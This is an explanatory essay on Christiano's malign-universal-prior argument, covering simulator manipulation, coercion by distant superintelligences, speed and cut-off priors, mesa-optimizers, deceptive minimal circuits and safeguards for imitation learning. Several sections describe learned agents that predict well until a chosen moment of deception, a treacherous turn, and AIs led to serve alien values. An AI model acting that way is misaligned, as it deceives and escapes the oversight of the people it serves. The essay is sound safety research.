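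UDASSA's main attraction is that it works in an infinite world. Suppose infinitely many identical people are in numbered rooms. They can't divide their confidence about which room they are in equally, because equal shares would add up to either zero or infinity. Giving less weight to people in rooms with longer numbers keeps the total finite. Christiano also argues that UDASSA handles a puzzle about minds on computers. If a computer two atoms thick splits into two computers one atom thick, it is hard to say when one mind became two. Under UDASSA, the total weight stays the same throughout the split, so we don't need to decide when that happened.

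Carlsmith doubts that any of this is a good guide to who one is. In one example, programs are written with three symbols, each extra symbol divides the weight by three, and the shortest way to pick out a person is by room number in binary. Room 10 is 1010 in binary, which is three symbols longer than room 1, so the person in room 1 has 27 times the weight of an identical person in room 10.

A bet shows how odd this is. Someone wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, remembering nothing in between, and each time has to decide whether to accept a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2. On these weights she is 75% likely to be in room 1, so she should expect to gain

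(0.75 × $30) − (0.25 × $70) = $5.

But if she accepts both times, she loses $40 overall in every run of the experiment. Carlsmith doesn't believe that she would really find herself in room 1 three times out of four. If the weights express concern instead of probability, using them means caring three times as much about one person as about an identical person, because of their room numbers.

Matolcsi has a similar doubt, finding it natural to give simpler worlds more weight but "very wacky" to give some moments within a world more weight because they are easier to locate. A friend who holds the second view remarked that humanity must have done its souls a great favour by creating the hottest object in the known universe, since people near such a conspicuous event are easier to locate.

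For someone who accepts UDASSA, putting a copy of the user in an easily described place, as in Christiano's argument, makes the copy count for more rather than exploiting a flaw in the prior. If most of the weight of the user's experience is in simulations where the strange event happens, then a forecast of the strange event is correct.

This applies best to simulators who run complete copies of the user, as in Adversaria. Manipulators who only calculate what a camera will record, and write the readings into an output channel, may not create anyone who has the user's experiences. If they don't, their final false reading is true for no observer, and it can mislead a believer in UDASSA as much as anyone else.

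Even with complete copies, the user doesn't have to give in. In the earlier example, her experience has a weight of 2^−490 in her own world and 2^−390 in the simulators' world, which is about 10^30 times as much. But her decision also affects other people in her own world. If programs divide neatly into a part for the world and a part for the place within it, all the places in her 300-bit world together can weigh as much as 2^−300. If her decision affects a billionth of that, those effects matter about 10^18 times as much as the copy's single experience, and the simulators would have to offer something comparable in their own world to change her mind.

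These figures are invented, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone could replace them with real ones. To show why, Carlsmith imagines ten identical people in rooms numbered with the first ten primes. They wear hats of different sizes, and some of the hats have singing pigeons on them, one of which will invent advanced AI. Each person's weight depends on whether the shortest program finds people by their primes, their hats, their pigeons or something nobody has thought of. Carlsmith also wonders why such a program would pick out a person at all, when a quark should be much easier to specify in the language of physics. A believer in UDASSA has to compare program lengths to know whether she counts for more at home or in a simulation, and these are the same unknown lengths that Christiano and Cohen couldn't agree on.

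## Would a capable agent avoid the universal prior?

An agent that can't compare those program lengths still has to decide how far to rely on the universal prior. If it knows Christiano's argument, it could reject the prior, adopt it but correct the forecasts for manipulation, or adopt it but refuse to do what the manipulators want. The second option requires the agent to know how the forecasts are wrong, and the third requires it to recognise what the manipulators want.

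### Would anyone rely on it?

Mikulik doubts that anyone would use the prior in its true form, except an AI that reasons about the prior abstractly and is naive enough not to worry about manipulators. This naivety would be odd, because to work out what the prior predicts, the AI has to consider what beings in other worlds would write and why, and then believe them anyway.

Christiano also expects capable systems to think of the problem. Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, had a page about a closely related danger, *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. In a comment on that page, he wrote that if humans can imagine such scenarios, trying to stop sophisticated AI systems from considering them seems futile. He was much more optimistic that straightforward strategies could prevent the harm, and he thought researchers should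 deal with less strange failures first.

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* described the problem as one of bad acausal trades, but still expected real AI to avoid such scams. The first superintelligences would reason with rules of thumb, as people do, and would ignore the scams for the same reasons people do. Later ones would formalise their reasoning only after rediscovering all these thought experiments, and would choose something much smarter than the universal prior. This seems plausible for an AI that chooses its own prior, but not for one whose designers fix its prior before it is wise enough to object.

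It may also be hard to tell whether an agent has avoided the problem. In an older exchange, one participant argued that the problem arises in most realistic designs, including ones that make no reference to the universal prior. Any realistic AI has to predict an environment far more complicated than itself, so it has to reason abstractly instead of simulating everything. If it finds a compelling reason to think that an alien superintelligence called Mu has strong incentives to simulate it, then it seems rational for the AI to believe that it is probably inside Mu's simulation. On this view, an agent that rejects Solomonoff's formula still needs a reason to reject this argument, which looks sound.

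### If nobody uses it, it looks safe to use

Suppose capable agents avoid the universal prior. Manipulators can work this out, and they leave the prior alone because they gain nothing by influencing one that nobody uses. The prior then contains little except honest predictions, so capable agents have good reason to use it. Once they do, manipulators again have a reason to corrupt it.

A small game with invented payoffs illustrates the circularity. The user gains 1 by relying on an honest prior and loses 9 by relying on a corrupted one. The manipulators lose 1 by corrupting the prior and gain 1,000 if the user then relies on it. Neither side can see what the other has done.

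| | Manipulators corrupt it | Manipulators leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **User relies on it** | User −9, manipulators +999 | User +1, manipulators 0 |
| **User ignores it** | User 0, manipulators −1 | User 0, manipulators 0 |

In every box, one side would do better by switching. The only equilibrium is one where both sides act at random. If the manipulators corrupt the prior with probability p, the user gets an average of

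(1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p

from relying on it. The user is willing to choose at random only if this is zero, so p must be 0.1. If the user relies on the prior with probability u, the manipulators get an average of 1,000u − 1 from corrupting it, so u must be 0.001.

So if a million users play this game, about 1,000 of them rely on the prior. About 900 of those get honest predictions and gain 1 each, while the other 100 lose 9 each. The gains and losses cancel, so the users as a group are as well off as they would be if the prior didn't exist.

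Raising the stakes for one side changes the other side's behavior. If the manipulators' prize grows from 1,000 to a million, they still corrupt the prior 10% of the time, but only one user in a million relies on it. If the user's loss grows from 9 to 999, the manipulators corrupt the prior only 0.1% of the time, because any more would drive the users away.

Now suppose the user can commit first and the manipulators can predict the commitment. If the user commits to always relying on the prior, the manipulators corrupt it and the user loses 9. If the user commits to relying on it slightly less than one time in a thousand, corrupting it is unprofitable, so the manipulators leave it alone, but the user gains only about 0.001 on average.

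Committing to limit what a forecast can decide helps much more. If the user consults the prior only on matters where a successful lie would be worth 0.9 to the manipulators, less than the 1 they must give up to tell it, they won't lie. The user can then rely on the prior every time and collect the full gain of 1. For example, a civilisation might use the prior to forecast the weather, but never to decide who should hold power. Catching lies could also work, but a user who always relied on the prior would have to catch more than 99.9% of them to remove the incentive to lie.

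The manipulators would also like to commit first. If the user could predict that they would corrupt the prior slightly less than 10% of the time, the user would always rely on it, and the manipulators would gain almost 100 on average. But neither side in Christiano's argument moves first in any ordinary sense, because each only reasons about the other. If each side makes the commitment that suits it best, the probabilities are almost the same as in the equilibrium.

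The circle also depends on everyone being sophisticated, because a few naive participants on either side are enough to make avoiding the prior the right choice. If more than one user in a thousand is naive and relies on the prior regardless, and the manipulators can't tell which ones, the manipulators do best to corrupt it every time, so every careful user should avoid it. Careful users should also avoid the prior if confused or stubborn manipulators corrupt it more than a tenth of the time whatever anyone does, even if the clever manipulators have given up.

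A cautious user does better if the manipulators can tell users apart. Manipulators gain from the anthropic update by ignoring unimportant decisions, so they would also ignore a user who predictably keeps the prior away from important ones. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu guesses that they would care about only one universe in a million to a billion, and perhaps one decision in a thousand there. Ignoring the rest would save them about 30 to 40 bits.

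### A policy of not responding

An updateless agent takes into account how simulators would react to its policy, so it might try to keep the universal prior and remove their incentive to manipulate it. Simulators who want influence run copies of an agent because they expect this to change what the agent does. If the agent will act exactly as it would have without them, they gain nothing and have no reason to run the copies.

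In 2025 a commenter on Wyeth's post tried to state this more formally. Let q be the agent's real world, and let q_M be a world where a manipulator M simulates everything the agent observes in order to influence it. M is malign towards the agent if the agent's observations O make M's world the likelier one:

P(q | O) < P(q_M | O).

But M runs the simulation only if it expects to gain influence, so the right-hand side depends on what the agent would do. The commenter says that side is greatest if the agent takes the simulation into account and zero if the agent doesn't.

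Zero seems too low, since some simulators will misjudge the agent and others will try regardless. The policy also has to be very reliable, because with the game's payoffs, simulators would keep trying as long as the agent gave in more than one time in a thousand.

The other participant in the exchange objected that beliefs come first, since the agent's picture of its situation already depends on the prior. The agent would see manipulators in the prior as facts about the world. It can't simply decide to act independently of its beliefs because it suspects they have been manipulated against it, since that suspicion is also a belief.

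The commenter who favoured refusal replied that an agent's picture of the world includes a rough picture of itself, and that this affects which worlds it expects to be in. In a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a fortune in one box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second box alone. An agent that knows it will leave the second box alone should think it very unlikely that the predictor got this wrong. Similarly, an agent that knows it will ignore simulators should think it unlikely that any are trying to influence it.

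The objector then asked the commenter to forget about simulators and imagine an agent whose world model suddenly predicts that most of its available actions will lead to disaster. The model is a black box, so the agent can't see why. The two never agreed on what it would mean for this agent not to take the simulation into account.

Much seems to depend on whether the agent can see the reasons behind its forecasts. If it can see that the predicted disaster is a punishment from simulators, it can ask whether they would bother to threaten someone who was sure to refuse. If it sees only the disaster, it can't tell a threat from a genuine warning of an earthquake, and if it ignored all such warnings, a real earthquake would kill it. The universal prior's forecasts come without reasons, so an agent that wants to refuse threats has to study the programs that produce the forecasts as well.

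### What Mu could do to an agent's values

In the Mu exchange, the participant who had raised the problem agreed that an agent using updateless decision theory would act as though it were outside the simulation, because its copies outside have far more influence on the universe. Matolcsi recommends this weighting by importance, which an agent could use without being updateless. But the agent has to know what is important, and an AI may still be learning that.

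Suppose the AI learns its values by inferring what a person wants from what they do. Mu's hypothesis is that the AI is watching a "muman", which looks and behaves like a human but has Mu's values. Everything the AI has seen so far fits this hypothesis as well as the ordinary one. If its prior favours Mu's simulation, the AI will conclude that it ought to serve Mu. Weighting by importance can't correct this mistake, because the AI now thinks Mu's goals are the important ones.

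Someone else objected that Mu can tamper only with the AIs it simulates. If the AI's policy is to act as though it is outside the simulation, the simulated copies will learn false values but the real AI will learn the right ones, so Mu can't influence the real AI unless the AI lets it. The reply was that nobody knows how to specify which hypotheses to leave out. The objector had overlooked that the policy needs a formal definition of a simulation hypothesis, and accepted the reply.

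Such a definition is hard to write because programs don't come with labels. As Xu's python^10 example showed, even a benign program may work by running another program. A rule that excludes every program that contains another would exclude many benign hypotheses, and a looser rule might fail to exclude Mu.

Another participant agreed that updateless reasoning fixes some of the possible problems, but thought something like the universal prior still plays a part in every credible proposal for working out an AI's values. If so, a designer can't avoid the prior just by keeping it out of the AI's ordinary forecasts.

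### Threats, offers and lies

Refusal works best against threats. In discussing how a powerful AI project should treat outsiders, *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* describes a threat as an attempt to shape people's incentives in a way that they would be better off precommitting not to go along with. By this definition, simulators have no reason to threaten someone who has reliably made that commitment. Kosoy applies the same idea to metacosmology, the study that the Holy One used to work out who might be simulating it. This knowledge could be useful but also dangerous to have, and anyone who studied the subject would need to precommit not to accept blackmail from potential simulators.

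Refusing offers has a bigger downside, because some of them may be worth accepting. Matolcsi proposes one such offer, a reward for sparing humanity, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* briefly discusses the idea under the name "anthropic capture". An AI that ignores all simulators would ignore this offer too. So designers who give an AI that policy to protect it from hostile aliens lose one way of influencing it if it turns against them.

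An agent could try to accept fair offers and refuse only threats, but to tell them apart it would need to know what the simulators would have done otherwise. Suppose they promise a simulated civilisation another million years if it serves them, and say they will switch it off if it doesn't. The same message is a threat if they would have let the simulation run that long anyway, but closer to an offer if they would never have started it without the prospect of a deal.

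An agent can't reject a false prediction that nobody has detected. A laboratory building a machine to cure a disease can't protect itself by doing the opposite of what the prior recommends, because that would be a bad policy whenever the prediction hadn't been manipulated.

Some false predictions might never be detected. A commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that a deceptive predictor could lie about options the user is unlikely to choose. Suppose an agent asks what would happen if it built each of two reactors, and the manipulators falsely predict that the safer one will explode. The agent builds the other one, which works as they predicted. It never tests the false prediction, so the manipulators' program keeps all its weight and they can use the same trick again.

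The agent can remove the incentive for such lies only by keeping the forecasts from affecting any decision the manipulators care about. For those decisions, it would in effect not be using the prior.

### Coercion by a distant superintelligence

The danger that Arbital describes doesn't depend on the universal prior. Suppose a distant superintelligence simulates many AIs that a local AI can't tell apart from itself. The most likely explanation of the local AI's observations is then that it is in one of these simulations, where the superintelligence controls the facts. If the AI has been told to do whatever its programmers really want, and it believes its programmers are whoever causes the keystrokes it detects, then in the most likely world they could be anything the superintelligence chose to put there.

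The superintelligence never touches the real AI. All the harm comes from the AI's own model of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote about the problem on Arbital, expects the attack to work by default under three conditions:

- The AI asks what kind of world is causing its observations, and treats itself as part of that world.
- It thinks distant superintelligences probably care about what happens here and use a decision theory (such as updateless decision theory) that treats their choices as linked to the AI's predictions of those choices.
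- Someone can redirect its goals by changing what it believes about its environment.

The superintelligence would gain control of everything the local AI could ever reach, and would use only the much smaller resources needed to run the copies. It would prefer to make the AI expect the copies without running any. But if the AI can predict the superintelligence well enough to detect this deception, the superintelligence may have to run them.

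Christiano's comments on the page discuss the second response, correcting the errors. If the AI makes only a few mistakes because it thinks it may be in a simulation, people can limit the damage by correcting each one. They would still have to ensure that a few mistakes can't do serious harm, which is hard because every prediction system the AI uses could make the same mistake at once and keep making it until a human steps in. But if the AI is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation, it might make tens of thousands of mistakes. Christiano would call that a failure of learning, because after being wrong a hundred times, the AI should have learned the general lesson that it isn't in a simulation.

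Such learning could be quick. Suppose the AI starts with odds of 100,000 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis that simulators interfere at half of all important decisions. Each important decision without interference halves the odds, so after 17 of them the AI thinks the hypothesis is probably false. But if the hypothesis is that simulators wait for one particular decision, its odds don't fall until that decision arrives.

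According to one reply to Christiano, the AI might not be making an error. Simulating a young AI takes extremely little compute, so a distant superintelligence might run a million copies. The AI would then be right to think that it was probably a copy, and a safeguard that removed only false beliefs wouldn't help. Christiano answered that treating itself as equally likely to be the original or any of the copies would be a critical failure of learning by the AI, and that calling the resulting beliefs true or false relies on too many philosophical assumptions.

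### What it costs not to think about aliens

In Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, Yudkowsky advises designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens at all. Besides coercion, he worries that the AI might simulate a hostile mind that then escapes the simulation, give in to blackmail by an alien it has imagined, or harm conscious beings by simulating them in detail. The advice covers any AI except a "Sovereign", his term for a fully autonomous AI that acts on its own values. He knows of no task that would require a more limited AI to think about distant superintelligences.

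A restriction on thinking about aliens is hard to impose because a capable AI would have other reasons to think about them. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilisations in a large universe. An AI that can't consider aliens can't answer this sensibly, and its understanding of astronomy and the origin of life may suffer too. Its designers would also have to keep it from working around the restriction whenever thinking about aliens would help with some other goal.

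A critic found the worry about simulating a hostile mind unconvincing. The critic argued that speculating about aliens would help build powerful AI only if ordinary AI development were extremely slow. An AI with that much computing power would surely be thinking about how to think, so what matters is whether it judges its own robustness accurately. The critic also argued that people who raise crazy-sounding concerns need especially strong arguments, because otherwise researchers will stop listening to real ones. The reply was that some designers may want a very intelligent AI whose limited goals lead it to use only a fraction of its intelligence. A hostile mind inside it could be smaller and still more dangerous, because nothing would limit its goals.

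An AI that doesn't model other civilisations also can't take part in acausal trade. That may be a small loss if such trades rarely work, and the AI could postpone them until its designers understand the risks better.

Yudkowsky's advice also makes it harder to correct for manipulation, because an AI that can't think about manipulators can't check whether a forecast comes from them. This may not matter for threats, which can't affect someone who never thinks of them, but a program in the universal prior has the same weight whether or not the user has considered who lives inside it. Charlie Steiner thought that users who had never heard of Christiano's argument were in the most danger, and an AI that followed the advice while relying on the prior would be in the same position.

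## Does the argument apply to predictors that can be built?

Any AI that people build, whether or not it approximates the universal prior, will have to penalize programs for using computation or limit how much they use. The universal prior does neither, and either change might shut out manipulators who need a huge amount of computing power.

### Charging for running time

In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which favours programs that are both short and fast. In its simplest form, a program's weight is

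2^−(length + log₂(running time)) = 2^−length / running time.

Doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit to the program does.

In the earlier example, the manipulators' program is 390 bits long and the intended model is 490 bits long. Suppose the intended model needs 10^100 steps to simulate the user's universe, and the manipulators' program needs 10^120 because the manipulators' world has to contain simulations of other worlds. A third program, which models only the street in front of the camera, is 700 bits long but needs only 10^15 steps.

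| Program | Length (bits) | Charge for running time (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators' world | 390 | 399 | 789 |
| Intended model | 490 | 332 | 822 |
| Street only | 700 | 50 | 750 |

The manipulators' program is 310 bits ahead of the street model under the universal prior but 39 bits behind it under the speed prior, which gives the street model about 500 billion times as much weight.

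This is still a fairly mild penalty. Ten times as much computation adds only 3.3 bits, and simulating a whole universe adds a few hundred. A program that doesn't simulate the universe has to describe the street's details directly, which could easily add more bits than that. If the street model took 1,000 bits instead of 700, the manipulators would be 261 bits ahead of it.

### Reasoning about simulators without running them

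Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Reflective Oracles*, didn't expect the speed prior to be enough. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a scenario in which people want to know what someone in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year. They ask a predictor, get the answer at once and act on it. Elsewhere, aliens have built real planets that look like Earth, called "zoos", and use nanobots there to control what the person in the room says.

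A program that simulated a zoo and everything around it would be heavily penalized for its running time. But a program could contain the laws of physics and a general method of reasoning, and use them to estimate the probability that the Earth is in a zoo. Taylor thought such a program could be short and fast.

In the example above, physics and finding the camera take 490 bits. If a method of reasoning takes another 150 bits and runs for 10^20 steps, which adds 66 bits, the total is 706 bits. The abstract reasoner then takes 44 bits fewer than the street model. If the reasoner concludes that the Earth is probably in a zoo, the user's forecast will reflect that conclusion, although no program has simulated any aliens.

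A reader asked whether the program would still have to simulate the aliens to work out what they would make the person say. I think this objection weakens the threat but doesn't remove it. A program that puts some probability on a zoo but can't predict the aliens' message has to spread its forecast over many possible messages, so the user gets a vague forecast instead of a convincing lie. But if the question is whether to switch on a particular machine, there are only two answers, and it may be easy to guess which one the aliens would prefer.

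### Induction with a cut-off

A predictor can also have hard limits. In the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one commenter suggested giving equal weight to every program of some fixed length N and stopping each one after T steps. Equal weights still favour short programs, because each one appears many times with different values in its unused bits. A participant in *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* concluded that this method barely differs from Solomonoff induction.

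*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) defines a similar prior that keeps the original formula but limits the length of the output and counts only programs of at most L bits that print the data within s steps. A computer can calculate this sum, but only for very small programs. A machine that does 10^18 steps per second could run every 50-bit program for a million steps in about 20 minutes, but it would need 40 billion years to do the same for every 100-bit program.

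*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives an error bound for the cut-off method. For any program within the limits, the method's total expected surprise is at most the program's total expected surprise plus the program's description length. For example, if a 5,000-bit program predicts a camera's readings with an average surprise of 0.01 bits per reading, its total surprise over a million readings is 10,000 bits, so the cut-off method's total is at most 15,000 bits.

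This bound is useful only if a program within the limits predicts the data well, whereas Solomonoff's requires only that some program generates the data. Bushnaq notes that people predict many things well with modest computing power, but doesn't know why that is possible.

The commenter on Wyeth's post saw such a bound as a reason to trust cut-off induction. An opponent pointed out that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes too much computation. The remaining programs would be whatever a brute-force search found to work, rather than scientific theories about the world. The best of them might be another prediction method with a better prior and perhaps goals of its own.

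The commenter replied that most of science also consists of efficient approximations. Besides, a general predictor P₁ that works by finding and running a specific program P₂ will hardly ever be the shortest way to run P₂.

That is right if both use the same language, because going through P₁ only adds P₁'s length. But suppose P₂ takes 5,000 bits to write directly, and P₁ is a 300-bit program that uses a better language, in which P₂ takes only 2,000. Going through P₁ then takes 2,300 bits, which is 2,700 fewer than writing P₂ directly. However, a plain interpreter for the better language would save about as many bits without having any goals. So a better language explains why the shortest program might go through P₁, but not why P₁ would contain an agent.

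The two also disagreed about whether the error bound excludes programs with goals. The opponent said that such programs can predict very well on average and choose when to make a mistake, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bound rules them out. The commenter answered that the bound limits the total expected error over all the data. The opponent had already accepted this and is right that it doesn't exclude these programs, since Solomonoff's own bound also permits a single deliberate error at a well-chosen moment. The commenter granted that the bound assumes programs can only output predictions, whereas a real program might try to exploit the hardware it runs on.

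### A search that finds an agent

Nobody can try every program of useful length, so in practice developers search for a good predictor instead, usually by gradient descent. This method repeatedly makes small changes to a neural network's parameters to reduce its errors. The resulting network might itself be an agent.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) calls the training process the base optimizer. A trained model that also searches for ways to achieve an objective is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on. *Embedded Agency* compares this to evolution, which selects organisms for reproducing. Evolution produced humans, who are mesa-optimizers, and some humans now understand evolution well enough to manipulate it.

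This worry is more general than Christiano's argument about the universal prior. The agent exists because a search for accurate predictions found it, and it might predict accurately because it has worked out that the search keeps only good predictors. It doesn't live in another universe, and it doesn't need to use an unusual decision theory or guess how a program reads its world.

The two have the treacherous turn in common. Favouring short programs doesn't prevent one in either case, because the deception requires no extra code. But *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent needs time to think before it can deceive successfully, which suggests selecting for programs that do as little computation as possible.

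### Can the smallest circuit contain an agent?

In May 2018 Christiano posed this as a precise problem in *Open question*, asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", his word for a goal-directed agent that solves the problem only because this currently serves its goals. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, each of which acts once. It can't loop, so repeating a calculation takes more gates, and the smallest circuit for a task is roughly the one that computes least.

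He suspected not. If the daemon uses complicated reasoning to answer the question "Should I predict well?", a smaller circuit could omit that reasoning and have the answer "yes" built in. It would predict just as well, and it would contain no reasoning that could later produce a different answer.

This is hard to turn into a proof because the daemon's reasoning may be hard to separate from the useful calculation. In the worst case, the circuit could be cryptographically scrambled so that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove. A proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to build it.

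One reader proposed a counterexample in which a circuit has to predict what Paul would say after thinking for n steps, for any n up to 100. An honest circuit could chain together 100 copies of a one-step simulator and add a selector that reads out the answer after step n. A smaller circuit leaves out the selector and always reads the last answer. It still passes the tests if the simulated Paul never changes his answer after step n on any question that might be a test. On other questions, he could use the extra steps to change his answer.

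Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave a more general argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019):

1. Suppose there is a set of tasks for which the fastest method of searching for a good model sometimes finds a deceptive one.
2. Combine the tasks into one big task, in which a circuit has to work out how to do whichever of them it is given.
3. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest circuit for the big task contains that search method, because storing a separate solution for each task would take more gates.
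4. On at least one of the tasks, the search finds a deceptive model, so the smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

For example, 1,000 separate solutions of 10,000 gates each would take ten million gates, while a circuit that learns each task as needed might take 200,000. Choosing the smallest circuit keeps the search method small, but the model the search finds doesn't have to be the smallest or fastest for its task.

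The argument's first step is the assumption that some fast search produces deceptive models. The argument shows that requiring a small circuit doesn't remove this danger, but not that the danger exists. A reader noticed that the reasoning uses no fact about deception, so it would apply to any property that fast searches sometimes produce. Someone else later denied that search is the most efficient way to do the tasks people now give neural networks. If that is right, the smallest circuit might not contain a search.

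Christiano didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity as well as speed. Neural networks, for instance, usually reuse the same parameters in many places (weight sharing). Taylor reported Christiano's view that networks without weight sharing are probably benign, since each step of computation then needs its own parameters. With weight sharing, a network can repeat a simple rule with few extra parameters. Taylor thought a large enough convolutional network, which applies one small rule all over an image, would have the same problem as Solomonoff induction because it could simulate the Game of Life.

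### The prior inside a neural network

The way a network learns from limited data also amounts to a prior. In *Better priors as a safety problem* (2020), Christiano called this prior "wrong" because it makes networks need more data than they should and generalise in ways people wouldn't endorse.

His explanation starts from what makes a prior universal. A prior P is universal if, for every computable prior Q, there is a positive constant c such that

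P(x) > c · Q(x) for every string x.

If c is 2^−300, P can never be more than 300 bits behind Q. That gap hardly matters with enough data, but with limited data P may do best by relying on a program that uses Q, like the 300-bit program with the better language. Christiano calls such a program an indirect model, as opposed to a direct model of the world. He expected indirect models to dominate for realistic data, because choosing a random program isn't a very good prior and an intelligent agent could think of a better one. In his view, this is how goal-directed beings come to dominate Solomonoff induction.

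He thought that similar points apply to neural networks, and that the wrong prior might also put safe AI at a disadvantage. The wrong prior may cause more trouble on some questions than on others. An AI with certain simple goals might never need to answer the hard questions, but an AI that people want to be useful and safe would need to. As a remedy, he proposed learning a better prior from people.

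In 2020 this was mainly an intuition about networks. Bushnaq's 2025 post makes part of the comparison exact. Imagine choosing all of a network's parameters at random. Some functions come up far more often than others, because many different settings of the parameters produce nearly the same function. Bushnaq defines a function's cost in bits by this frequency:

cost = log₂(volume of all settings / volume of settings that give nearly this function).

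Suppose one function requires 100 parameters to be correct to within a thousandth of their range and leaves the rest free. Specifying each of the 100 takes about ten bits, so the function takes about 1,000. A function that requires only 50 such parameters takes about 500 bits, so it is about 2^500 times as likely to come up. Bushnaq proved that if a network learns by Bayesian updating from this starting point, its total error satisfies the same kind of bound as cut-off induction. The proof doesn't require the future data to resemble the training data.

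The theorem doesn't show that the functions with a low cost are the ones with short programs. Bushnaq splits that claim into two conjectures. The first is that a prior over programs predicts almost as well as a network's prior, apart from the bits needed to describe the network. Bushnaq thinks something like it is true, because a computer can simulate any network. The second is that a network's prior predicts almost as well as a prior over programs. Bushnaq thinks this is false for networks in general, since many kinds can't imitate a general computer. It might hold for transformers (the networks behind language models) when they write out intermediate steps, but Bushnaq found this harder to prove than expected.

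The second conjecture matters more for Christiano's argument, because it would imply that networks share the universal prior's biases. Even if true, it wouldn't directly cover ordinary training, because gradient descent makes small local changes and doesn't calculate a Bayesian average over every setting. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* describes Bushnaq's argument that training is "maybe, sorta, kind of" an approximation of Solomonoff induction that takes little compute. The error bounds have been proved, but the match between the two priors is still a conjecture, and the extension to ordinary training rests on an analogy.

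Experiments provide some evidence that networks can learn to predict in this way. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained standard networks on the output of random programs. Larger networks did better, and the large transformers also applied what they learned to other tasks. On simpler data, where each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits, the largest transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network) matched the best possible predictor.

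In theory, networks trained on such data converge on Solomonoff induction as the amount of data and the limits on the programs increase. This assumes that a network can represent the right predictions and that training finds them, which Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic. The researchers also built a preference for short programs into the data, so the experiments don't show how strongly networks favour short programs when trained on ordinary data. And programs that run quickly enough to produce training data in bulk do too little computation to simulate a civilisation.

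### Predictors of human behaviour

Language models are first trained to predict text, most of it written by people. In *Prosaic misalignment from the Solomonoff Predictor* (2022), Cleo Nardo extends the worry about a malign prior to a Solomonoff predictor trained on human text. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that a system trained to imitate people is unlikely to cause human extinction, whether through the influence of beings in other worlds or through an agent that arises inside the system.

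One argument that advanced imitators are safe starts from the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. A system that did so and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should imitate well. This is good reason to expect ordinary errors to be harmless, but it doesn't address an agent that imitates people almost perfectly and departs from human behavior only once.

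Cohen and Hutter repeat Cohen's case against Christiano's argument, which is that a direct program could sample important data without simulating any manipulators. They add that if the explanation involving manipulators were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too. Some people in the debate about whether the prior is wrong accept that conclusion. Cohen and Hutter also note that Christiano considers his argument possibly, but not probably, correct for the advanced AI that people will end up building.

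They give two separate arguments against an agent that arises during training. The first is that the agent's experience gives it little reason to believe in a future it could influence. The computation ends after each prediction, and none of the agent's choices has ever had a visible effect on the outside world. The simplest explanation of this experience is a brief computation with nothing after it. This argument is plausible for a pure imitator, but much less so for a model that developers later train by letting it act and see the results.

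Second, training would probably gradually remove the agent. Some part of the network has to do the imitating, and during training the agent's only useful job is to let that part work. Cohen and Hutter write, "A rock could do that." The parameters that make up the agent would reduce errors more if they did something useful, so gradient descent would change them. The agent can't prevent this, because it can only choose whether to approve the imitation, which gives it almost no control over how training changes thousands of parameters.

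This argument resembles Christiano's intuition that a smaller circuit could skip straight to "yes", and it has a similar weakness. It is most convincing if the agent and the imitating part are separate. If the same parameters do both jobs, training can't remove one without damaging the other. Cohen and Hutter say the argument isn't conclusive.

Nobody appears to have observed a trained system being manipulated in the way Christiano described. A model that deceived its developers to pursue its own goals would be evidence for the broader worry about learned agents, but not for influence from other worlds. To find evidence of that influence, researchers would have to look inside the model and show that it made a false prediction because it had reasoned about what beings in other worlds wanted it to predict.

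## Can a prior or predictor be made to resist manipulation?

Cohen and Hutter think that a system trained to imitate people is probably safe as it is. In case they are wrong, Cohen has also helped design a safeguard under which the system acts alone only when its leading hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks the person it is imitating. Other researchers have tried to remove the manipulators' advantage by changing the prior itself.

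### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that keeps many models of the person it imitates, whom they call the demonstrator. It weights the models by how well they have predicted the demonstrator's choices so far. At each step:

1. It ranks the models by weight and consults the leading ones. A model makes the cut if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
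2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading model gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

For example, suppose three leading models give a driver a 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 probability of braking, and accelerating is the only alternative. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, so it brakes with probability 0.8, accelerates with probability 0.05 and asks the driver with probability 0.15. If one leading model gives braking a probability of 1 and another gives accelerating a probability of 1, the lowest probability for each action is zero and the imitator always asks. So when manipulators lie, their model disagrees with the true one, and the driver's answer exposes the lie before it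 does harm.

This works only if the true model makes the cut. Suppose the manipulators' models each outweigh the true one, and together outweigh it by 1,000 to 1. The true model has 1/1,001 of the combined weight, so α has to be below about 0.001. If the designers choose 0.01, the imitator never consults the true model. The manipulators' models may then all tell the same lie, and the imitator acts on it without asking. (Manipulators that are each lighter than the true model can't push it out in this way, however many there are, because the rule counts only the models ranked above it.)

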